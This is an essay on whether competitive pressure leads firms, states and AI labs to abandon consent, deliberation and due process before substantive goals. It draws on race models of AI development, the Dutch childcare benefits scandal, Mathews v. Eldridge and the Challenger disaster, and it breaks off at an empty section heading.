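# Why consent, deliberation and due process give way before substantive goals under competitive pressure

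## What are procedural values, and what would it mean for them to go first?

A procedural value concerns how someone makes a decision, whatever the result. Consent, deliberation and due process are the best-known examples. A substantive goal is a result someone wants, such as victory in a war, a profit, a cure or an AI system that does no harm. Most organisations profess both. For example, a hospital wants its patients to recover and asks their permission before it operates, and a tax office wants to catch fraud and lets suspects reply.

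Students of public administration make nearly the same distinction. De Graaf and Paanakker's *Good Governance* contrasts performance values, which concern output and outcome, with procedural values, and examines the conflicts that public officials perceive between them. These conflicts grow sharper under competitive pressure, which is an actor's expected loss from being slower or costlier than a rival. Many people suspect that firms, states and laboratories in a race keep their goals but drop the procedures that governed how they pursued them. The ordering claim is a more precise version of this suspicion. It holds that actors under competitive pressure give up procedural values before substantive goals.

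### Consent, deliberation and due process

Consent is permission from the person affected, who knows what they are agreeing to and can refuse. A photographer who wants to use a customer's portrait in an advertisement tells her where it will appear, and she says yes or no. If he leaves out that the advertiser is a moneylender, she has not consented to that use. She also has not consented if she works for him and expects him to fire her for refusing.

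Deliberation means weighing reasons with others before a decision, with enough time to change it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deliberative Values* gives the example of a group comparing two local policies on electric vehicles. One favours the areas with the most electric vehicles, which seems sensible, but someone points out that these areas are affluent and that poorer ones would lose resources. The other would divide people who depend on the roads for work from people who work at home and like a quiet street. A group that considered only the environmental benefit would have missed both problems.

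Due process means that before someone loses something important, they get notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A student accused by her teacher of copying an essay receives due process if the school tells her the charge, listens to her answer, and has someone other than that teacher decide. *Position* (Rane, 2025), a paper on automated decisions and American law, explains that notice gives a person the reasons for the coming decision and the hearing gives her the chance to contest them. The American constitutional right covers many important government actions, though not every decision, but the same elements describe a fair decision by a school or a company.

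It is not entirely settled which values count as procedural. *Right Or Wrong, It's Democracy*, an essay on political legitimacy, lists consent, beneficial effects and democratic procedure as separate grounds of legitimate authority, so it does not treat consent as part of procedure. But consent concerns how a decision is made rather than what it brings about, so it is procedural in the sense used above. Speed and low cost complicate the category further, because people want a court to be quick and affordable as well as careful. Procedural values can therefore conflict with one another, a problem Michalski (2018) studied using a survey. Someone who cuts a hearing short, for example, may be trading one procedural value for another. Consent, deliberation and due process matter most for the ordering claim because they all take time.

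### What a procedure is worth

In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguished three kinds of procedural justice by whether we have a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to reach that result.

Perfect procedural justice has both features. For example, several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If one of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece, he will cut equal slices, since that gives him the largest piece he can hope for. Rawls thought such cases rare, if not impossible, where much is at stake.

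In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard of a correct outcome, but no feasible procedure always meets it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial. A court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, yet a trial that follows every rule can still convict an innocent man.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. If people make a series of fair bets, voluntarily and without cheating, whatever distribution of money results is fair because fair bets produced it. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, illustrates the same idea with a lottery, where the justice of the results depends on the procedure. The entry groups the cake and the trial together as "impure" cases, in which the justice of the procedure depends on its results.

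Rawls concluded that in the pure case the procedure must actually be carried out, which bears directly on races. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from some series of fair gambles, so if the mere possibility were enough, almost any distribution would be fair. Consent works similarly. The right use of the customer's portrait is, within limits, whatever use she agrees to, and a photographer who doesn't ask cannot make up for this by arguing that she would probably have said yes. A trial is different because its verdict can be wrong by a standard outside the trial, and later evidence can sometimes expose the mistake.

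A second distinction cuts across Rawls's three kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of democracy says a decision method can be evaluated by its outcomes compared with those of other methods, or by qualities inherent in the method, such as its fairness among people who disagree. A trial can be valuable in both ways. It finds more of the guilty than guesswork would, and it treats the defendant as someone entitled to answer, which has value even when his answer changes nothing. Rawls reasoned similarly about access to offices and careers. He held that even if closing some positions to certain groups left everyone better off, including the excluded, the excluded would still be right to feel unjustly treated.

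What an actor in a hurry must show to justify dropping a procedure depends on why the procedure matters. If a consultation matters only because it catches errors, a faster method that catches as many errors can fully replace it. If it also matters because the people affected are entitled to a say, the faster method replaces the error-checking but leaves them without that say. In disputes over emergency shortcuts, one side often points to good results while the other objects that people were denied a say, which good results do not remedy.

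### From value erosion to the ordering claim

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, used the term "value erosion" for the way competition wears values away. He began with the familiar worry that AI developers who believe the winner of a race takes everything have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. He then argued that, under intense competition, decision-makers have the same incentive to sacrifice any other human value that trades off against competitive performance. His suggested examples from the world economy are non-monopolistic markets, privacy and relative equality.

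Dafoe describes two mechanisms. In the short run, a person in charge chooses to give something up. In the long run, nobody has to choose, because competition can favour the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that do without a value that puts them at a disadvantage, and bad values may then become permanent. Dafoe made the case in a single paragraph of an essay about research priorities, in cautious language ("could include") and without working through any of the examples, so it is best read as a hypothesis about incentives.

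Dafoe does not specify in this argument which values give way first. Two of his three examples, open markets and relative equality, are states of affairs rather than ways of making decisions. The third, privacy, is procedural only to the extent that it depends on a person's permission. Elsewhere in the essay he worried about deliberation, but he blamed social media and possible mass manipulation, neither of which requires a race.

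The ordering claim is narrower, and so easier to refute. Suppose a firm has promised to consult outsiders before each release and to meet a fixed safety standard. Both promises slow it down, and competitive pressure is rising. If the firm drops both together, that is value erosion, but it does not support the ordering claim. If it relaxes the standard but keeps consulting, that is also value erosion, and the ordering claim is false for this firm. The firm fits the claim only if it stops consulting while still keeping to the safety standard. "First" can mean earlier in time, which one firm's history can show, or at a lower level of pressure, which requires comparing firms.

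The claim that procedural values go first can become true by definition. If the substantive goal is to win the race, racers keep it because an actor that gave it up would no longer be racing. A better test is a goal that also takes time or money to achieve, such as making a vaccine that protects people or a product that meets its safety standard. The actor could then save time or money by giving up either the goal or the procedure, so its choice helps show which it gives up first. Relative equality may not be anyone's goal in a given race, so its loss is weak evidence about the order in which racers give up what they say they want.

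### How procedures give way

A hypothetical town requires a public hearing sixty days before its council approves a factory. A neighbouring town is trying to attract the same investor, and the council wants the jobs. It has four ways to keep the hearing from obstructing approval.

- *Repeal.* The council abolishes the hearing. Everyone can see that it has done so, and bringing the hearing back takes a new vote.
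- *Exemption.* The rule stays for ordinary projects, and the council excuses those that it labels urgent. Much then depends on how many projects acquire the label.
- *Shortening.* Sixty days become ten. This is a matter of degree, since residents may manage to read the plans in ten days and certainly cannot in one.
- *Survival in form without effect.* The council holds the hearing on schedule, after it has privately promised the investor his permit.

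The last is the hardest to recognise from outside, and two welfare cases illustrate it. Idaho's health and welfare department used a statistical tool to set the aid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and software produced the notices of cuts. Recipients got notice and had an appeals process. But as Rane recounts, the notices made it very difficult to find out why a budget had fallen, so recipients could not effectively challenge the cuts, and 39 percent of these adults had no legal guardian to help them through a lengthy appeal. The department itself estimated that the tool would leave 15 percent of people with too little. The recipients' lawyers won *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) by arguing that such notice fell short of due process.

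The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which de Graaf (2025) describes in *Value-Based Governance*, was far larger. Between 2013 and 2019 the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their entire allowances. Safeguards were in place throughout, and an inspector with a checklist would have found none missing. Tax officials manually reviewed the parents an automatic system had flagged, but they rarely corrected its result. Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, almost always ruled against them. When an official worried about the painful outcomes asked for legal advice, the lawyers told him that everything complied with the law.

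### A test for cases

A case counts in favour of the ordering claim only if we can establish which procedure the actor dropped and in which of the four ways, which demanding goal it kept pursuing, and that competition caused the choice. The last is usually the hardest to establish. Useful signs are that a rival moved shortly before the change, that the decision-makers cited the rival in records from the time, that a similar actor without rivals kept the procedure, and that the procedure returned once the race was over.

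The Dutch case supplies the first two facts and fails on the third. Individual scrutiny lost its effect, and the fight against fraud continued with a strict new law and 25 million euros for 200 extra staff. But the Dutch state was not racing anyone. The pressure came from public outrage over an earlier fraud, in which a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits. Australia's Robodebt programme fails in the same place. Officials there cut back human investigation and calculated many people's supposed debts from averaged earnings, in order to recover 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. (They did not get the savings either. A court found the programme unlawful, and the government set about repaying more than a billion dollars. Keeping a goal, for the purposes of the test, means continuing to pursue it, not reaching it.)

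People in charge can sacrifice procedure to a goal they consider urgent enough, even without competition. The *Foreword* to a *Michigan Law Review* issue similarly complains that process has become subservient to substantive ends in American law in general, and attributes this to growing passion about outcomes. Anyone who blames competition for the loss of a procedure has to show that it added something to this ordinary tendency.

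Two easy mistakes in applying the test make the ordering claim look stronger than it is. The first is to miss that an actor has quietly redefined its goal. A childcare benefit exists to get money to the parents who are entitled to it, and preventing fraud is a condition on how the state does so. After 2013, Dutch officials treated preventing fraud as the most important aim. An observer who records the goal as "combating fraud" will conclude that the goal survived and only the procedure failed, when support for parents who qualified had failed too. Observers can avoid this mistake by taking the goal from documents that predate the pressure and judging the actor against that wording.

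The other mistake arises because dropped procedures are easier to notice than diluted goals. When a hearing is cancelled, the people who meant to speak at it know. A firm that tests its product less severely can still publish a pass, and an outsider needs the old test, the new one and some expertise to notice the difference. A collection of cases from newspapers and court files will therefore contain too many dropped procedures and too few diluted goals, even if competitors sacrifice the two equally often. Hollow procedures of the Idaho kind are also hard to spot, which offsets some of this bias but probably not all of it. The fairest cases for the test are those in which the actor had written down both the procedure and a measurable version of the goal before the race began.

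## How does a race turn a delay into a loss?

Suppose two equally good firms are competing to sell scheduling software to a chain of hospitals. The contract is worth $100 million, and the firm that finishes first will probably get it. Each firm has planned a review in which nurses and patients can object to the design before it is final. If both firms hold the review, or both skip it, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips it, that firm's chance rises to 70% and its rival's falls to 30%.

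The review does some good. Nurses and patients get part of the benefit, and the firm gets part of it too, perhaps as a better reputation. The captured benefit, *b*, is the part of a procedure's benefit that goes to the actor who pays for the procedure. If the firm receives *b* whether or not it wins the contract, its expected payoffs are these:

| | Rival holds its review | Rival skips its review |
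|---|---|---|
| Firm holds its review | 50 + *b* | 30 + *b* |
| Firm skips its review | 70 | 50 |

When the rival holds its review, the firm does better by holding its own only if 50 + *b* is more than 70. When the rival skips its review, 30 + *b* must be more than 50. In both cases *b* must exceed 20, so the firm doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

Suppose each review is worth 60 in total and the firm captures 15 of that. If both firms skip their reviews, each still wins half the time but expects 50 instead of 65. The nurses and patients lose the remaining 45 from each cancelled review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both managers could cancel their reviews even if they sincerely believed in them.

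The general condition is that an actor keeps a procedure only if

captured benefit > change in the probability of winning × value of the prize.

The value of the prize is how much better off a firm is if it wins than if it loses, so it is larger for a firm that would go bankrupt without the contract. The condition doesn't include the review's total benefit, so the firm would still skip a review worth 1,000 to the patients and 15 to the firm.

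The change in probability depends on how close the race is. In an exchange with readers of his essay, Dafoe suggested thinking of competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much an actor's chance of winning rises with each extra bit it invests. The slope is flat if luck decides the race, or if one competitor is so far ahead that effort makes no difference. It can be steep when the competitors are level. If skipping the review raised a firm's chance only from 0.5 to 0.55, a captured benefit of 6 would be enough for the firm to keep the review.

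If a review benefits only the winner, for example by preventing lawsuits over the finished software, it is harder for a firm to justify when its rival skips its own. In that case *b* must exceed about 67, compared with 40 when the rival holds its review.

### Why the review goes and the product stays

The condition treats a procedure as time spent before the finish, while a goal is usually part of the prize. If a firm gives up on making software that can schedule at all, it will finish early but have a product the hospitals won't buy. Giving up the review instead makes the firm more likely to win the contract, which is still worth 100. This is the main theoretical reason to expect competitors to give up procedures before goals.

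The argument works only for goals that the buyer checks. Suppose the firm also wants its software to give patients who speak little English the same waiting times as everyone else. Testing for this takes two months, and the hospitals haven't asked about it. Equal waiting times are a substantive goal, but the race puts as much pressure on the firm to drop the test as to drop the review. The hospitals could also protect the review by refusing to sign without a record of it. The condition therefore predicts that racers drop whatever is slow and unrewarded, whether it serves a substantive goal or a procedure. Procedures give way first to the extent that whoever awards the prize checks results more often than procedures. That is plausible, because a buyer can try out a product but can't observe a meeting held a year ago.

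A firm could refuse to race. With a captured benefit of 15, it would expect 45 while its rival expected 70, and it might not survive many such contracts. This is the long-run side of value erosion. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that technology only opens the door and that it is "military economic competition that forces us through".

### The objection that safety sells

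One reader of Dafoe's essay objected that competition doesn't always push firms to cut corners on safety. Buyers of cars and baby products often pay more for safety, and manufacturers advertise it. The reader agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but he attributed this to harm that falls on third parties. He thought there would be no big problem if an unsafe AI could harm only its developers and their customers.

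By this condition, he is right when safety brings in more than skipping it saves, since a price premium is a benefit the company captures. If crash-testing a child seat brings in 25 in extra sales and skipping the test is worth 20, the manufacturer tests. Buyers must care about the danger, be able to tell a tested seat from an untested one, and be willing to pay more for it. They may not be willing even when the danger is their own. Someone in the same exchange pointed out that only 2 percent of Ford's buyers took seat belts when the company sold them as a 27-dollar option.

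AI developers often can't count on such a premium. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Also, the people a procedure protects are often not the buyers, as when the hospitals pay for the scheduling software but the review is for nurses and patients.

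Dafoe first replied that by safety he meant only what remains after setting aside whatever helps a competitor perform. This rescues his claim but makes it less informative, because competition by definition doesn't reward that remainder. His second, stronger reply was that competitors can waste their own resources even when nobody else is at risk, as bidders do in an auction where everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. Each software firm likewise loses 15 even if we ignore the harm to nurses and patients. Harm to third parties makes the problem worse, but the loss requires only that one firm improves its odds by worsening the other's.

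### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar trade-off among any number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

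Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The price is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. Gain and price balance at

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

and teams take every precaution once μ is at least *e* × *n*. The number of teams matters here because of captured benefit. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, so each new competitor makes them worth less to the team that takes them.

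The three authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 1 and μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this example, adding teams greatly increases the risk. Halving the enmity between five teams that know nothing cuts it from 60 percent to 20 percent. A larger μ always lowers the risk, because cutting corners then helps a team little compared with skill.

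"Racing to the Precipice" describes the effect of information as surprising. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes just enough risk to discourage the runner-up, so its safety level is the gap between the two divided by the enmity. A close race is therefore dangerous even if both teams are excellent. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but here it can lower it, because a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

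### The Chicago model

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of arriving first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but slows arrival. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that doom is possible.

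Their result about the number of firms resembles that of Armstrong and colleagues. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom. The new result is that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above that size, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

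Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose the software firms faced a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 400. Each would expect to lose 120, far more than it could expect to win. But a firm that withdrew while its rival carried on would still expect to lose 120, and would give up its chance at the contract. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that the risk of an AGI catastrophe that all players would share does not affect their decision to race.

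The risk cancels out completely only if the firm's conduct doesn't affect it. If skipping the review raised the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the firm would count 1 percent of 400, or 4, against skipping. Adding the 15 it captures from the review brings the total to 19. That is still less than the 20 it gains by skipping, so the firm would skip, and its rival would bear another 4.

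The paper considers mergers, regulation of resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and a cautious public competitor, but claims only that these remedies help in some environments. Restricting computing power, for instance, can backfire when there are few firms, because extra resources leave more room for safety and can lower the risk, even though they always bring AGI sooner. Bueno de Mesquita added that a firm may sincerely want regulation that binds everyone. Both software firms would vote for a compulsory review, since each expects 65 with it and 50 without it.

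The paper also finds that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. A commitment would not have this effect in the software example, where the threshold is 20 whatever the rival does. Whether a unilateral promise helps therefore depends on details that the simple condition leaves out.

### The price of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much a month of delay must improve safety before a lab will accept it. He modelled three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. He measured safety in points of hazard, where one point adds roughly one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe when that chance is small. Under a common rule for all three labs, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.25 points,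 enough to make up for getting the money later. A racing lab requires 8.3 points. Of the increase, 0.5 arises because the lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 because it fears losing the prize.

In this calculation, a month's delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5 percent through worse odds alone, so a two-month public consultation would reduce it by roughly 5 percent. These figures are illustrative, because Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research and then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose that share. The 7.5 points are the amount needed to explain such a race.

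Gan's results are less encouraging about promises than the Chicago paper's. In his calibration, when one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way. If the prize is small compared with the rest of what a lab has at stake, a little restraint by one lab can even make the others speed up. Protecting safety work alone also reduces risk less than a common rule on research does. When Gan made every lab spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the labs raised the share they spent on research from 50 percent to 75. The risk of catastrophe fell from 75 percent to about 54, compared with 6 percent under a common rule on research.

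### Races in which firms hold back

Repeated competition can change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the software firms compete for a new contract every year, and each holds its review as long as the other does. With a captured benefit of 15, a firm that skips its review gains 5 this year. If its rival then stops holding reviews too, the firm that skipped first loses 15 every year afterwards. Two reasonably patient firms would therefore keep their reviews, even though 15 is less than 20.

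*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of restraint between two firms that can change speed at any moment. Both firms earn profits as they go, but once the leader gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold, a disaster could end the profits of both. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until the safety threshold or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh point out that in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of the Chicago paper, by contrast, each developer decides once and for all.

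This difference reverses the effect of knowing a rival's progress. A firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues' teams can't respond to one another over time, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to take risks. The later result suggests that firms can more easily hold each other to holding a public hearing than to leaving its outcome open, because the outcome can be fixed in secret. Repetition won't help much, however, if the firms believe the first winner will take everything, leaving no second contract.

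That belief may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the AI race between countries is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because the prize may be smaller than racers suppose and partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the two-firm example, with a captured benefit of 15, both firms would hold their reviews if the contract were worth less than 75. Overestimating the prize can therefore lead racers to abandon a procedure they would otherwise have kept.

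### From safety to consent and deliberation

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts placed competition among AI developers and states among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. These estimates are beliefs rather than measurements, and the experts had in mind the release of unsafe systems. The models are also about safety, so they apply to consent and deliberation only by extension, which changes the numbers.

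A developer gets some of the benefit of its own safety precautions, because a disaster would hurt it too. But when a company uses someone's portrait without asking, the harm may fall entirely on that person. Unless customers or courts would penalize the company for not asking, it gains almost nothing by asking, so consent will probably give way under less pressure than safety does. Deliberation might hold up better, since a review can catch a mistake that would have delayed the company longer than the review did.

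The models also can't show whether competitors give up procedures before goals. Armstrong and colleagues represent a team's precautions with a single number, and firms in the Chicago model divide one stock of resources between speed and safety. Neither model separates a review from a safety standard, so no competitor can cancel the review and keep the standard.

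## Why are the costs of procedure visible at once and the benefits late?

In the software race, both managers knew that a review was worth 15 to their firms, but a real manager would have to guess its value. She can see at once that the review delays the launch from March to May, while much of the benefit comes later or in a form that nobody measures. If she guesses too low, she will cancel a review that was worth keeping even in a race.

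The review with nurses and patients could benefit people in four ways:

| Benefit | When it appears | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors avoided | Months or years after the launch | Someone able to compare reviewed software with unreviewed software |
| Acceptance by people who lose | After the decision, as fewer complaints and appeals | The hospitals |
| Better information | During the review | The firm, by counting the changes it makes |
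| Respect for those affected | During the review | The nurses and patients, if someone asks them |

Only the first two benefits are late. A firm that learns of a serious fault in the second week of a review can easily see what the review was for. Respect is also immediate, but the firm has no measure of it, so delay and poor visibility are separate problems. Avoided errors are both late and hard to see. If the designers fix a screen that would have hidden some night shifts, nurses don't miss those shifts, and nobody records the accident that didn't happen.

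### What the time is for

Some of the time a procedure takes goes to tasks like booking rooms and copying documents, which can be done faster without harming anyone. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022), a paper about automated decisions, explains why the rest is harder to cut.

One reason is that the relevant facts may not exist yet when a decision is made. Susser imagines a message in which one social media user calls another a bastard and threatens to kill him. A program that judges the message within a second will probably classify it as abuse. Later messages may show that the two are friends and that one had just lured the other to a surprise party. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the information that settles the matter comes after the decision.

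The people concerned also need time to respond, because they have to understand a judgment before they can learn from it or contest it. Much of the reason to deliberate is that a conversation can change direction, so a quarrel can end in agreement if nobody cuts it off.

Delay has no value in itself, however. Susser notes that Americans expect their legislature to be slow and their criminal trials to be speedy, partly because a defendant may be in jail while awaiting trial. Sixty days' notice of a hearing is useful only if residents can get the plans and study them. Someone who wants to shorten a procedure should ask what the extra days would contribute, since sometimes they would contribute nothing.

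Cutting useful time from one stage of a process often adds time to a later one, which Susser calls displacement. Social media companies automated moderation and accepted many mistakes, then had to build slow appeals processes when users demanded a right to contest decisions. The first stage looks efficient because the costs it creates appear in another stage's budget. For a firm in a race, displacement can be worthwhile even when it saves no time overall, because a week saved before the launch may decide who wins the contract, and the appeals come too late to affect that.

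Managers are especially likely to overlook a burden that has moved to a later stage if they measure only the first. Indiana used an IBM system to automate enrolment in its welfare programmes, replacing caseworkers who had helped applicants through a complicated bureaucracy. Susser, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's history of the project, reports that the contract made call centre response time a key performance indicator, but not the accuracy of decisions. This gave call centre workers an incentive to close cases prematurely.

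### A manager judged on launch dates

The call centre workers needn't have been careless or indifferent to applicants, because the same thing happens to a willing employee in the model Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

An employer wants an employee to do two tasks but can measure only one. The employee finds an hour of either task equally tiring and doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours. On a fixed salary, she will therefore work that many hours and divide them however the employer asks.

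Now the employer adds a bonus for the measured task. Each hour on the unmeasured task costs the employee the bonus she could have earned in that hour, so she moves all her hours to the measured one. She will do both only if an extra hour on either earns her the same amount. The employer can't pay for what he can't measure, so an extra hour on the unmeasured task earns her nothing. If he wants both tasks done, he can't pay her for an extra hour on the measured task either.

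Suppose the manager of the scheduling software has 100 working days before the launch. On a fixed salary, she spends 80 preparing the product and 20 on the review. Her director then offers her $500 for each day she launches ahead of schedule, and each day she cuts from the review brings the launch forward by one day. Holding the full review would now cost her $10,000 in lost bonus. The manager in the model would cancel it for a bonus of any size, because she has no preference between the two tasks. A manager who cared enough about the review to give up $600 of her own money for each day of it would cancel it only if the director offered more than $600 a day.

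The director's best policy may be to pay nothing for speed, even if he can measure it perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a case in which the product is worthless without the unmeasured work. They use the result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Homeowners can't easily measure attention to detail, so a bonus for speed could lead builders to neglect it. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor the quality of the work and so can reward speed without losing quality.

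The building example suggests measuring the neglected task. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive another remedy: put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in a second job. One person would run the launch and earn the bonus, while a colleague on a fixed salary would run the review.

The conflict can also disappear if one task makes the other easier. A review that finds faults early may shorten the preparation for launch, in which case the bonus gives the manager a reason to carry out the review.

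This assumes that the employer decides how to pay. A firm in a race can pay its manager a fixed salary, but its own income still depends on the hospitals, which will reward whichever firm finishes first. The director therefore feels the pressure from which he has shielded his manager, and whether the firm carries out the review again depends on how much of the benefit it captures.

### Weighing a hearing

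Courts sometimes have to say how much procedure is worth its cost. In 1972 a state agency concluded, mainly from medical reports, that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and the American government stopped his disability benefits. He could have had a hearing later, but he argued that due process entitled him to one first. He lost. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), six justices against two held that a written procedure was enough before the cutoff. The majority weighed three factors:

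1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

These factors amount roughly to a formula. The government should add the hearing if

reduction in the chance of error × loss from an error > cost of the hearing.

The majority gave no such formula and said that financial cost alone doesn't decide the matter, but an example with invented numbers shows how the balance works. Suppose the written procedure wrongly ends benefits in 12 of every 100 cases, and a prior hearing would reduce this to 4. A person who wrongly goes without benefits until an appeal succeeds suffers hardship worth $3,000. The hearing is then worth 0.08 × $3,000, or $240 a case. Holding it costs $150, plus an average of $200 in payments to people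 who turn out not to qualify, because everyone's benefits continue in the meantime. The total of $350 is more than $240, so the government can skip the hearing. If the hardship were $5,000, the hearing would be worth $400 and the government should hold it.

Officials are also least likely to know how severe the hardship is. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a successful claimant receives back pay, so his "sole interest" is in getting the income without interruption. It accepted that the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year, but thought a disabled worker would usually need the money less than someone on welfare. Back pay can't undo the hardship a family suffers during that wait. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children had to sleep in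 one bed.

The second factor was nearly as uncertain. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that judges reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions that claimants took to a hearing. Among all denials of benefits, the reversal rate was 12.2 percent, or 3.3 percent excluding reversals that the agency made itself at an earlier stage, usually within a few months. These rates leave out people who wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed, and they include some reversals based on new evidence rather than an earlier mistake.

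The majority called the cost of extra hearings and continued payments the "most visible burden". Nobody had measured this cost reliably either. The two sides' estimates varied widely, and the majority said only that it "would not be insubstantial". Evidently, a cost can weigh heavily in a decision without being measured if everyone can easily picture it.

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw objected that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected value. He argued that it should have considered the different theories of what due process is for. One such theory is that due process protects people's dignity by letting them take part in decisions about themselves. The Court's formula gives this no weight, so a hearing that corrects no mistakes has no value under it, even if the claimant badly wants to tell the official what losing the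 money would do to his family.

An economist might answer that the formula only needs a term for dignity and participation, which in the example would be enough to justify the hearing if valued at $110 a case. But no agency keeps the records needed to calculate that figure, and anyone who thinks claimants have a right to speak will object to putting a dollar value on it at all. The majority reasonably answered the second objection by pointing out that money for hearings may come out of what the same programme can pay other deserving people, so somebody bears the cost whether or not a court considers it.

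Even a sound balance can go out of date. *Adaptable Due Process*, a law review article, argues that automated eligibility decisions and cuts to legal aid have made existing welfare procedures less effective, so courts may need to weigh the factors again.

### Twenty skipped checks

Experience can mislead a manager about what a check is worth. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for how people come to accept as normal something their own standards once treated as a warning.

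The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings meant to seal the joint failed. Engineers had first found a damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, though the design allowed for no damage. They studied the problem and decided that enough of the ring remained to be safe, and the shuttle flew again without harm. Later flights brought back more damaged rings, and each safe return made further damage easier to accept. The evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold would stiffen the rings, but their managers overruled them.

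Skipping checks can look profitable for a long time even when it loses money on average. Suppose each skipped check saves $10,000 but carries a 2 percent chance of an accident that costs $2 million. The expected loss from each skip is $40,000, four times what it saves. Yet a manager who skips 20 checks has about a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) of causing no accident and saving $200,000. If thirty managers did the same, about twenty of them would have a record of fast launches and no accidents, and their firms might well promote them.

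The manager is right to treat a harmless skip as evidence against the check, but it is very weak evidence. If she began by thinking it equally likely that the check removes a 2 percent risk and that it does nothing, then after 20 harmless skips she should still think there is a 40 percent chance that it works. It would take 109 harmless skips to lower that chance to 10 percent.

*Challenger* is an awkward case for the claim that procedure gives way first, though. In Vaughan's account, managers largely followed the safety rules, and she rejected the popular explanation that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. They held formal reviews before each flight and documented each decision to accept a damaged ring. The standard for a safe ring slipped, and that is a substantive matter. One could reply that the reviews had survived only in form, but the standard still gave way while officials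 were holding them.

### Goals that also pay late

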